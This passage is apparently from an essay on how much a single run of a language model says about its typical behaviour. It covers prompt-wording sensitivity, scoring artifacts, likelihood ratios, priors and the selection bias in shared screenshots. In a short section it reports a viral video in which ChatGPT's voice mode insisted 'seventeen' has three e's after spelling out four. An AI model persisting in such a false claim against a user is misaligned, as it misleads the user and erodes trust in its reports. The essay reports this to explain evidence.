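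Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this kind of error accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions and scored the results in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and takes the highest, without letting the model write an answer. In the second, the model writes freely and another language model judges whether its answer matches the correct one.

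With the traditional method, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and the average correlation between rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the scoring software recognised equivalent expressions, the rankings were about equally stable with both methods, so a language model is not always necessary as the judge.

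This casts doubt on the most dramatic early numbers. Sclar and colleagues mainly used the same kind of probability comparison, and Mizrahi and colleagues accepted only an exact match on many tasks. Some of the largest drops in *Brittlebench* may have a similar cause, since its software accepted only a letter inside a special answer tag. When the prompt included solved examples, quotation marks reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B to 10.7%. Random guessing would score about twice that, so many of the model's answers were probably missing or unreadable.

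Rewording the prompt still changes some results when the scoring is better. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 wordings. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong, which the researchers take as evidence that wording hardly matters. On the other 27%, at least one wording changed the result, and on GPQA Diamond that share was 48%. The average score can stay almost constant across wordings even when the model gets different questions right.

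### Stable averages and unstable answers

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined this pattern in 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and six sizes of the open model Qwen3. The models wrote free answers to factual questions and mathematics problems, so option letters could not distort the scoring. GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased each question several times, and automatic checks removed paraphrases that were too similar to the original or changed its meaning.

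Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but results on single questions changed far more. Qwen3 1.7B, a small model, got 16.9% of the questions in the benchmark TruthfulQA right in their original wording. Using the most common verdict across all wordings gave the same percentage, but the two verdicts differed on 23% of the questions. In the worst case, an even smaller model gave both right and wrong answers to 47% of a set of school mathematics problems.

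Stronger models were more consistent, but not on every kind of task. GPT-4.1's verdicts conflicted on 8% of the problems in MATH-500 and 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. The researchers counted "not attempted" as a separate verdict on the factual questions, so some conflicts didn't involve a correct answer. For example, a model that guessed wrongly with one wording and said it didn't know with another would count as inconsistent.

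The percentage of questions with a conflict also depends on the number of wordings. Each school mathematics problem had about eight paraphrases plus the original. A model with an independent 98% chance of answering each of nine wordings correctly would make at least one mistake on 17% of the questions. GPT-4.1 had conflicting results on 15% of these problems, which is consistent with a model that rarely fails on any given wording.

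Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the problem. Human checkers disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6% of the school mathematics paraphrases they saw. If that proportion of all the paraphrases was faulty, nearly half of the sets of eight would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, GPT-4.1's original verdict differed from its most common one 2.0% of the time, down from 3.1%. For GPT-3.5, the rate stayed at about 13%. Faulty paraphrases therefore seem to explain a good part of GPT-4.1's inconsistency but almost none of GPT-3.5's.

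The researchers ran each wording once, a limitation the study shares with *Brittlebench*. They used deterministic settings to exclude chance, but rounding can still change commercial models' answers at temperature zero. Without repeats of the original wording, it's hard to say how many of the conflicts would have occurred without any rewording.

### Why swings cancel across a benchmark

Meincke and colleagues did run those repeats and found the same pattern. The polite and commanding prompts did about equally well over the whole benchmark, despite gaps of more than 60 points on single questions. The number of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs was the same for both prompts. The share it got right in most runs differed by 4 points, which could be chance. The difference was statistically significant in only one comparison, in which the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 points higher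 with the polite prompt.

Saying "please" changed scores on individual questions a lot but barely changed the average, because it helped on some questions and hurt on others. Suppose the difference in score between two wordings averages zero across questions, with a standard deviation of 20 points. In a test with n questions, the standard deviation of the difference in average scores is 20 divided by the square root of n.

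| Questions in the test | Typical difference caused by wording |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points |
| 5 | 9 points |
| 25 | 4 points |
| 198 | 1.4 points |

Adding questions cancels out wording effects that are specific to a question, but not the effect of a wording that is worse for every question. Sadrieh estimated that, on average across four small Llama and Qwen models, 54% of the sensitivity on single examples was specific to the example, meaning that no fixed ranking of the wordings from best to worst could explain it. The share exceeded 70% on two of the language tests but was only 15% on HellaSwag, the test of how a passage continues, because a few wordings there were bad for nearly all the examples.

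Meincke and colleagues also found an effect that did not cancel out. When they removed an instruction about how to format the answer, the share of questions GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 percentage points, but the share it got right in most runs hardly changed. The instruction seems to have made the model more consistent without helping it solve many more questions.

The distinction may explain why studies disagree about rankings. Mizrahi and colleagues used one reworded instruction for all the examples in a task, so any general advantage the wording gave a model remained in that model's average. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased about 53,000 questions individually, so the effects had many more chances to cancel out. They found that the scores of 34 models fell but their ranking remained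 fairly stable. The models' average accuracies also ranged from 24% to 87%, so a change of a few points could not move most of them far in the ranking.

An informal test usually consists of one question, or a handful, in the tester's own words, so the effects of wording on individual questions average out little or not at all. Two people could have asked GPT-4o the question with the 63-point gap a hundred times each, one politely and one as a command, and still reached opposite conclusions about whether the model could answer it.

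Giving two models the same prompt makes a comparison fairer, but the wording may still suit one model better than the other. The smaller Flan-T5 model did better, and the larger one did worse, when the instruction used "excludes" instead of "lacks". A tester who chose "excludes" would have underestimated the larger model's advantage, however many times they repeated the test.

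## How much one observation should change your mind

The strength of a single run as evidence depends on how probable its result was under each of the claims being compared. The same failure can be strong evidence for one claim and almost no evidence for another.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. *Weight of Evidence*, by the statistician Good, gives the example of a fair die and a loaded one that lands on six a third of the time. A six has a probability of 1/3 with the loaded die and 1/6 with the fair one, so the ratio is 2 in favour of the loaded die. Not throwing a six has a probability of 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with the fair one, so the ratio is 4/5, which slightly favours the fair die.

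How sure a person should be after the throw also depends on what they believed before it. Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the die is loaded starts with odds of 1/9. One six doubles the odds to 2/9, a probability of 18%. A second six doubles them again to 4/9, a probability of 31%, because the ratios of independent observations multiply.

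Good worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, and Turing used this method to add up many small clues. They measured evidence in decibans, a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibans correspond to a ratio of 10 and one deciban to a ratio of about 5/4. Good describes one deciban as roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive.

Turing also found that the average ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1. If the die is fair, the average ratio for the loaded die is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. So a ratio of 10 or more in favour of a particular false hypothesis can occur at most one time in ten. Strongly misleading observations are rare, but only if the observer reports every throw, including the dull ones.

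Some statisticians use the ratio without prior odds. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in a critical post titled *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), cites Richard Royall for the view that the ratio itself measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over the other. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (Vieland, 2016) reports that Ian Hacking stated this principle in 1965 but by 1972 doubted that a given ratio means the same strength of evidence in every application. In Bayes' rule, however, a ratio of 10 always multiplies the odds by 10.

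The prior odds also guard against concluding from one pass that a model never fails. After a single pass, a success rate of 100% has the highest likelihood, because no other rate makes a pass as probable.

### Strong and weak evidence from the same failure

Suppose a chatbot fails a riddle once, and a reader wants to know whether it always fails this riddle or passes 90% of the time. A failure has a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second, so it is ten times as likely under the first. A reader who thought the two equally likely should now be about 91% sure that the chatbot always fails. A reader who gave "always fails" only a 1% chance should raise that to about 9%.

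Another reader wants to know whether the success rate is 40% or 52%. A failure has a probability of 0.6 at the lower rate and 0.48 at the higher one, so the ratio is only 1.25, or about one deciban. After one failure, this reader should go from 50% to 56% sure that the rate is 40%. The ratio would rise above 10 after 11 failures in a row. But a model with a 40% success rate would also pass some of the time, and each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.77, so accumulating 10 decibans would take about 80 runs on average.

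A pass and a failure can also provide very different amounts of evidence. If the choice is between success rates of 90% and 99%, a failure favours the lower rate by a ratio of 10, but a pass favours the higher rate by only 1.1, because a pass is likely at either rate. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* that a single run can't separate a success rate of 60% from one of 99%, since a pass is the more likely result for both. In that case a pass favours 99% by a ratio of 1.65, though a failure would favour 60% by a ratio of 40. One genuine exception is enough to refute the claim that a model always succeeds on a prompt, or that it never does.

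### When one model passes and the other fails

Many comparisons that people share show model A passing a prompt that model B failed. Suppose that either A passes 80% of the time and B 50%, A passes 50% and B 80%, or both pass 65%.

| Hypothesis | Probability that A passes and B fails |
|---|---|
| A 80%, B 50% | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| A 50%, B 80% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Both 65% | 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.23 |

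The result favours "A is better" over "B is better" by a factor of 4, but it favours "A is better" over "they are equal" by a factor of only about 1.8. Someone who asks only which model is better will overlook the second comparison.

Suppose a reader starts by giving equality a 50% chance and each of the other hypotheses 25%. After the result, "A is better" rises to 42%, "B is better" falls to 10% and equality falls only slightly, to 48%. The screenshot is mostly a reason to doubt that B is better, and it raises the chance that the models differ only from 50% to 52%.

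The evidence is even weaker when the possible difference is smaller. If the success rates are 70% and 60%, as in the earlier example, the observation is only about 1.6 times as likely as it would be if the rates were reversed, and 1.2 times as likely as it would be if both were 65%.

### Predicting the next run

Comparing two or three exact rates is a simplification, because a real success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. A fuller calculation starts with a prior on p, which describes how plausible each success rate is before the run.

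The Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient choice. It makes the plausibility of each p proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). The numbers a and b work like counts of earlier passes and failures. Each new pass adds 1 to a, each new failure adds 1 to b, and the chance that the next run passes is a/(a + b).

Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every success rate is equally plausible. After one pass it becomes Beta(2, 1), so the chance that the next run passes is 2/3. Under a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, there is a 64% chance that the success rate is below 1% or above 99%. One pass turns it into Beta(1.1, 0.1), and the chance of another pass is 1.1/1.2, or about 92%. Under the uniform prior, it would take ten passes in a row to reach that figure.

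| Prior | Chance of a pass before the run | After one pass | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 50% | 92% | 8% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Uniform | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Uniform, updated with 70 passes in 100 runs | 70% | 70% | 69% |

The forecast of 2/3 does not show how uncertain the success rate still is. Under the uniform prior, after one pass there is still a 25% chance that the model fails the prompt more often than it passes. The central 95% credible interval for the success rate runs from 16% to 99%.

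The choice of prior matters a lot after one run, so it needs a reason. Kher and colleagues used the uniform prior when they tested which of two models' answers a judge would prefer, since they had little idea what to expect. For refusals of harmful requests they used Beta(0.5, 0.5), because they weakly expected a model to refuse a given request nearly always or nearly never. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) points out that a prior can also include earlier evidence about the model, as in the last row of the table.

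Researchers can also estimate a prior from data. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) had four models attempt 57 olympiad problems 24 times each, then calculated the values of a and b that best fitted each model's results. Someone with one run of a similar problem could start from such a prior instead of guessing one.

On very hard problems, a model that passes once may still be unlikely to pass again. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that in most of the problem sets it examined, the highest single-attempt success rate was only about 1% or 10%. If a problem is known to come from a set where no success rate exceeds 10%, the chance of another pass is at most 10%, even after the model passes once.

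### The argument that one try says little

These calculations make it possible to test a common piece of advice, that one try says little about a model's typical behaviour. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The model sometimes passes and sometimes fails the same prompt.
2. The success rates that people want to tell apart give a single result similar probabilities.
3. Success on one wording of one task is a poor guide to success on other wordings and tasks.
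4. Therefore, one try should only slightly change a person's view of the model's typical behaviour.

Which premises matter depends on what "typical behaviour" covers. The premise about other wordings is unnecessary for a claim about one exact prompt. It may be the only premise needed for a claim about a whole kind of task, because a model could get the same result each time a prompt is repeated and still pass on some prompts and fail on others.

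Critics of the advice can fairly object that one try is strong evidence when a model always passes or always fails the same prompt, as with many behaviours. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark about changes in land over four decades of satellite images, supports this objection for some models. The researchers ran 226 questions three times on each model. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, wrong all three times on 20, and had mixed results on 13. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, had mixed results on 100.

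Strong models are less consistent on some other tasks. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models on 50 simulated banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. In 25 of the tasks, a simulated colleague supplied information, approved payments and sometimes changed the instructions. Grok 4.7 passed some attempts and failed others on 22 of those 25 tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 9. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of agents that use scientific simulation software, GPT-5.1 took the test four times and got 118 of 200 questions right in some runs and wrong in others.

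The published counts also show how well one run predicts another run of the same prompt. These are the results for four combinations of model and test, averaged over the questions or tasks.

| Model and test | Overall success rate | Another run passes, after a pass | Another run passes, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, satellite questions | 88.8% | 98% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, banking with a colleague | 42.5% | 85% | 11% |
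| GPT-6 Luna, satellite questions | 40.4% | 64% | 25% |
| Grok 4.7, banking with a colleague | 36.5% | 44% | 32% |

The gap between the last two columns measures how much you learn about a prompt from one run. It is about 81 percentage points for Opus, close to what the Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior would give, and 39 points for Luna, close to what the uniform prior would give. For Grok it is only 12 points, so seeing it complete one of these banking tasks would tell you very little about its chances on a second attempt. The premise that a model both passes and fails the same prompt is therefore true of some models and tasks but mostly false of others, and you can't tell from a single run which case applies.

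One observation does little to distinguish a 40% success rate from a 52% one, but it does a lot to distinguish 0% from 90%. A single result is good evidence against a hypothesis that makes it very surprising, such as a failure when the claim is near-perfect reliability, or a pass when the claim is that success almost never happens.

Kher and colleagues found it unsafe to conclude from one pass that a model can do a task reliably, or from one failure that it can't do the task, though people usually draw these conclusions. In a single run, a web-searching agent based on GPT-5.4 nano correctly answered 17 of 27 questions, but repeated runs suggested that only about 6 had success rates above 90%. An agent based on GPT-5.4 mini failed 4 of 15 simulated household tasks in a single run, but completed two of those four in at least 10 of 15 repeated runs. The single runs used a temperature of 0 and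 the repeated runs a temperature of 1, which may explain part of the difference.

**Does success carry over to other wordings and tasks?** The objection about all-or-nothing behaviour is much weaker here, because a model that is consistent on one wording may not be consistent across wordings. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared repeating a question in the same wording with rewording it. When the small model Qwen-3 8B answered a TruthfulQA question twice in the same wording, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time. With two different wordings, the figure was 17.2%. Rewording produced more disagreement than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

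The difference can be much larger. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that use images to score how far a robot has carried out an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the researchers repeated the same instruction ten times, and 0.52 when they paraphrased it. Someone who repeated only one wording would have thought these models were very consistent.

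Suppose a model always passes with some wordings of a request and always fails with the others. One run then shows whether the wording used works, but it is still only a sample of one from all the possible wordings. If every possible share of successful wordings was equally plausible beforehand, one pass gives a 2/3 chance that another randomly chosen wording will succeed, the same chance that the uniform prior gives for a second run.

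Differences between tasks also limit comparisons of models. Kher and colleagues had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, answer 80 prompts many times, with another model as the judge. Overall, the judge chose GPT-4o mini's answers about half the time. But GPT-4o mini had more than a 75% chance of winning on 23 of the prompts, and GPT-4.1 nano had a similar advantage on about 20 others. Someone who tested only one of those 23 prompts, however many times, would be wrong to recommend GPT-4o mini for everything else.

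The advice is therefore sound for claims about a whole kind of task, and for narrower claims when the success rates being compared are close. It is wrong as a general rule about a single exact prompt, because someone who plans to send Opus 5.5 the same satellite question again can learn a great deal from one answer.

### The answer a user actually got

Users may reply that they don't care about a long-run success rate, because they have to live with the answer they got. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, Opus 5.5 overpaid suppliers by $21,320 in five of eight attempts. At a real bank, that overpayment would cost the same whether the model made it in most runs or once in a thousand.

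The loss is real, but it is weak evidence about what will happen next time. A bank that tried this task once and got one of the other three runs would have had no warning of the overpayment. Similarly, when GPT-6 Luna got a satellite question wrong, it had about a one in four chance of getting the same question right in another run. The user who got the wrong answer can fairly complain, but a reader who concludes that Luna can't answer that question is predicting future runs from very little evidence.

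A user may still be right to stop using a model after one bad result. The right action usually depends on the consequences as well as the evidence, as Good points out. Suppose a user needs a success rate of 99% and is 90% sure that the model has it, with a 10% chance that the rate is only 90%. One failure multiplies the odds of the lower rate by 10, and the user's confidence in the higher rate falls from 90% to 47%. If failures have serious consequences, the user has good reason to look for an alternative. But even at the lower rate, the model would succeed nine times out of ten, so the user would be wrong to tell other people that it usually fails.

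### Why small samples convince people

People tend to trust small samples more than they should, even if they have studied statistics. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971, reprinted 1982), Tversky and Kahneman describe a questionnaire they gave out at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association. They asked respondents to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had confirmed their theory with a statistically significant result (z = 2.23), and then to estimate the probability that 10 more people, analyzed separately, would also give a significant result. The median answer was 85%.

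A reasonable answer is slightly below 50%. The z-score measures how many standard errors a result is from zero, and for a given effect size it grows with the square root of the sample size. With half as many people, the same effect would give a z-score of 2.23/√2, or about 1.58. The second test, which was only for an effect in the predicted direction, required a z-score of 1.645. So even if the first experiment had measured the effect exactly, the second would fail slightly more often than it succeeded.

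Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people expect even a small sample to closely resemble the population it comes from. They called this belief the law of small numbers, a play on the law of large numbers. Under the law of large numbers, the average of a very large sample is almost certain to be close to the true average, but the average of a small sample may not be.

Expecting every answer to be typical can make a chatbot's failure seem more informative than it is. Suppose a model passes a prompt 70% of the time. A failure is then 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as probable if the model always fails as it is at the true rate. A reader who expects typical answers may think a model this good would fail only 5% of the time, which makes the ratio seem to be 1/0.05, or 20. That reader may apply Bayes' rule correctly and still become far too confident that the model always fails, because they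 used 5% instead of 30%.

The questionnaire went to only two small groups, and the respondents had nothing to gain from a careful answer. *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) reports two experiments on coin flips in which participants had a financial incentive to be accurate. They still overestimated how often short sequences would be balanced between heads and tails. With large samples, they made the opposite mistake and underestimated the chance of getting close to half heads. If people think about language models in the same way, they will give a single screenshot too much weight and a test with hundreds of runs too little.

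## Why the examples people share are not a random sample

The likelihood ratios so far assume that the reader would have seen the result whatever it was. Shared examples rarely meet that condition, because people post strange answers and not ordinary ones. This selection of which results get reported affects how much evidence a report provides. If people post every striking result and no dull ones, a post shows mainly that at least one person got that result.

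Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses a coin to show how the choice of examples affects what they tell us. The coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky argues that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

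| The speaker's rule | Likelihood ratio for "favours heads" | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they are | 8 | 89% |
| Report any three heads, if there are that many | 1.4 | 59% |
| Report every head | 1/16 | 6% |

Under the last rule, the speaker's silence about the other seven flips means they were all tails. A screenshot usually comes from something like the middle rule, where the speaker looks for a certain kind of result and reports it if it exists.

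### How easily luck produces a screenshot

Suppose a strange answer appears in 5% of runs, and 100 people try the prompt once each. The probability that none of them sees it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so at least one person sees it with probability 99.4%. If everyone who sees the answer posts it, a post is almost certain to appear. That would also be true if the answer appeared in half of runs, so seeing a post hardly helps distinguish the two rates. The absence of posts would be more informative, because it would make a rate of 5% very hard to believe.

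An apparent win for one model over another is even easier to produce by luck. If two equally good models each pass half the time, there is a 25% chance on any one question that A passes and B fails. A tester who tries five questions sees this at least once with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. A tester who would report a win for either model finds one in five questions 97% of the time. The resulting post can be accurate in every detail even though the models are equally good.

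### How unreported tries weaken the evidence

Let q₁ be the probability of the striking result on one try if the claim is true, and q₀ its probability if a rival claim is true. If someone makes n tries and posts whenever the result turns up at least once, the likelihood ratio of the post is

(1 − (1 − q₁)ⁿ) / (1 − (1 − q₀)ⁿ)

In the earlier comparison, "A passed, B failed" had a probability of 0.40 if A was better, 0.23 if the models were equal and 0.10 if B was better. The ratios fall quickly as the number of tries grows.

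| Tries behind the post | "A is better" against "they are equal" | "A is better" against "B is better" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If someone tries enough times, the result turns up whichever hypothesis is true, so the likelihood ratio approaches 1 and the post stops being evidence for any of the hypotheses.

The ratio stays high over many more tries when the rival claim makes the result nearly impossible. Suppose q₁ is 5% and q₀ is one in a million. The ratio is 50,000 for one try and still about 9,900 for 100 tries. It drops to 1.6 only after about a million tries. A rough check is to multiply the number of tries by q₀. If the answer is far below 1, luck is a poor explanation for the post.

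*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 unsolved conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and accepts only solutions that pass a proof checker. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of them with one attempt at each. In further, less systematic attempts, it settled three more but failed all 172 attempts on 56 others. A model with no mathematical ability would almost never write a valid proof of an open conjecture by luck, so the 172 failures hardly weaken the evidence that Astra can write such proofs.

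Failed attempts matter a great deal when estimating how often a language model succeeds. Astra settled one conjecture in all six attempts and another in one of three, but an announcement of a single success would look the same in both cases. It would also leave out the cost of the other attempts. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

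Dismissing every shared example as cherry-picked would be a mistake. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome evidence. A reader does this by calling posts cherry-picked only when they make a rival company's model look good.

### Three hidden denominators

Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced AI solutions to open problems as "a numerator without a denominator". The missing denominator can be how many times one person repeated a prompt, how many different prompts were tried, or how many people tried.

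The simplest way to select a favorable example is to repeat the prompt. A model that passes a prompt 20% of the time has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten runs, and a tester can post that run alone. AI developers sometimes do something similar openly. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* notes that models often write several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest, and compares this to several students working separately and handing in only their best paper. A system that picks its own answer without seeing the solution could do the same for a customer, so its success rate with ten drafts is a fair measure if the developer mentions the ten drafts. But if a person who already knows the right answer picks the run that matches it, no customer will get the resulting success rate.

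Trying many prompts has a similar effect, even if the tester runs each one only once. In January 2026, the mathematician Tao (2026) put the success rate of AI tools on the Erdős problems at one or two percent. With more than 600 problems open, that was enough to produce an impressive list of successes, mostly on the easier problems. AI has become much better at mathematics since then, but readers still can't work out the success rate from a list of successes alone. Tao adds in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that the number of attempts, the computing power and the amount of human help often go undisclosed.

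People also look for prompts that make a model fail. In 2024, users shared absurd AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, including one for "How many rocks should I eat?" Google wrote in its reply, *AI Overviews*, that practically nobody had asked this question before the screenshots spread. Even if a model fails on such a prompt every time, that shows little about how it answers the questions people normally ask.

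The number of people who tried something is the hardest of the three to discover, because the person who posts doesn't know it either. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) counted 89,346 people who had posted in a large online forum about the chatbot. The median person posted once, and about half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before. So most posters were not persistently looking for failures, and many could probably say truthfully that the strange answer came up on their first try. Believing them rules out hidden repeats, but thousands of other people may still have tried something and got a dull answer.

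When enough people use a model, even very rare errors happen regularly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation. An error that affects one in a million of them would reach about 150 people every week. Users also try a huge variety of prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) found that many prompts have a small chance, often below 1%, of producing a given unwanted behaviour, and that much of the risk in public use comes from the few prompts with the highest chance. The more people use a model, the more likely it is that someone will try one of those prompts.

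### Whether readers can correct for selection

Readers who know that an anecdote was selected can correct for the bias, but they can't recover the information lost through selection. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) analyses a mathematical model in which a sender has many true anecdotes and can share only one. If the sender's preferences differ even slightly from the reader's, the sender tends to pick an extreme anecdote, despite almost certainly having one that is close to the truth. A rational reader expects this bias and corrects for it, so the reader isn't misled on average, but the reader's estimate is less precise because extreme anecdotes vary more. For some kinds of anecdotes, the reader may learn more from a like-minded person with a single anecdote than from an expert with thousands.

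Unlike someone looking at a screenshot, this reader knows what the sender wants and how many anecdotes the sender had to choose from. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that reports are harder to interpret when the reader can't check how much data the sender saw.

Many readers don't correct for how examples were selected. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by the economist Enke in which participants estimated a quantity from a selected set of signals. Most completely ignored the selection or completely corrected for it.

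### The same problem in published research

Scientists have met this problem in their own work. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) describes an experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. By their dates of birth, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference, even though a song can't change anyone's age. The researchers got this result by making choices about the data and analysis that they left out of their initial report, to show how easily such results can be produced.

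They then simulated experiments with no real effect. A test at the usual 5% level should give a false positive 5% of the time. It did so 7.7% of the time when the researcher could add participants after a non-significant first result, 9.5% when the researcher could choose between two outcome measures, and 12.6% when the researcher could drop one of three experimental conditions. When the researcher could do all of these and also choose whether to adjust for gender, the rate was 60.7%.

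Someone comparing chatbots at home has much the same freedom to add another question, stop after a good result, or leave a third model out of the post. Simmons and colleagues stress that people can make such choices without bad intentions. A tester may sincerely decide that the first two questions were only practice and shouldn't count.

### Hidden settings and the "seventeen" video

Even a complete count of tries is misleading if the tester is wrong about which system produced the answers. On September 13, 2026, a content creator known as Husk posted a video that soon went viral. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". ChatGPT answered three, spelled out the word with all four, and still said there were three. It also said that its model was GPT-6.

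An OpenAI employee replied that an older model, GPT-Live-1, was answering. This model can pass hard questions to a stronger one but did not in the video. Husk asked why it didn't do so when a user kept objecting, and the employee conceded it was a good point.

The video is very weak evidence about GPT-6. If another model gave the answers, they were just as probable whether GPT-6 is good or bad at counting letters, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The video is better evidence about the product. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* reports that Husk asked GPT-Live-1 the same question the day after it came out in July and got the answer "two". Wrong answers two months apart suggest a real weakness, although Husk regularly makes videos of voice-mode failures and viewers don't know what else Husk tried. The voice's repeated insistence adds little because it all happened in one conversation,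 which counts as one run.

Few viewers could have spotted the mix-up. When GPT-Live-1 launched, it was the default for paying customers, while free users got a smaller version by default. Both relied on a separate model for harder work, and users could also choose among three levels of reasoning. An earlier voice mode had caused the same confusion. In April, Willison (2026) remarked that many people didn't realise it ran on a much older and weaker model, because they expected the AI they could speak with to be the smartest.

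### What gives a shared example its weight back

The most helpful detail to report is the number of tries. Suppose the tester with five questions reports that "A passed, B failed" happened on only one of them. With the same success rates as before, one such result in five is about 1.6 times as probable if the models are equal as it is if A is better. The full count therefore favours the models being equal, whereas the screenshot alone favoured A. Three such results in five would be 3.3 times as probable if A is better as they would be if the models are equal. Simmons and colleagues recommend using the word "only" when listing what a study measured, and a tester can do the same by writing "I asked only these five questions, once each."

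Fixing the prompt beforehand removes the temptation to look for a better one. In the model by Haghtalab and colleagues, a sender who can commit to a rule in advance generally passes on the most representative anecdote instead of an extreme one. A tester can do this by announcing the prompt, the models and the number of runs, then posting the result whatever it is. But if a thousand people do this and their followers share only the most surprising result, strangers will still see a selected example. The result has its full weight as evidence only for readers who would have seen it even if it had been dull.

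A full transcript with the settings shows whether earlier messages or custom instructions shaped the answer. Wunderlich, in *About the AI Roundtable*, complains that popular screenshots of one riddle were one-offs, "potentially polluted with user memories and settings". A transcript that others can open on the company's own site is also harder to fake than an image. Google said that many of the worst AI Overviews circulating in 2024, including one about smoking while pregnant, had never appeared. Some details may be unavailable even to an honest tester, as Husk found.

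Readers who can't get this information can decide to count the result either way, then run the prompt themselves in a fresh chat. The result won't depend on the poster's luck, though it will still depend on the poster's choice of prompt. It's best to do this soon, because answers can change. Most models now correctly count the r's in "strawberry", which they were once famous for getting wrong, and Gizmodo questions whether they can really count them or whether companies trained them on the answer to avoid embarrassment.

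## How many runs and wordings a comparison needs

A fair comparison of two models takes more runs than most people expect. The number depends on how different the models are and on whether the claim covers one exact prompt (the simplest case), every wording of a request, or a whole kind of task.

### The fewest runs that can show a difference

Suppose a tester gives models A and B the same prompt three times each, and A passes every time while B fails every time. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, takes the total number of passes as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them this unevenly. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs pass, all equally likely if the models are equally good. In two of them, one model gets all three passes, so the probability of a split this uneven is 2/20, or 10%.

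Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if this two-sided probability is below 5%. With three runs each, even the most extreme result, 3 to 0, is not significant. With four runs each, there are 70 ways to place four passes, so a result of 4 to 0 has a probability of 2/70, or 2.9%. A result of 4 to 1 has a probability of 14%, so only 4 to 0 is significant.

| Runs per model | Closest significant result if A never fails | Two-sided probability |
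|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | – |
| 4 | 4 to 0 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 5 to 1 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 10 to 5 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 20 to 15 | 4.7% |

With four runs each, even a very large difference will usually fail this test. If A passes 90% of the time and B 30%, A will pass all four runs and B none in only 16% of comparisons. A tester who gets 4 to 1 or 3 to 1 therefore has no reason to conclude that the models are equally good.

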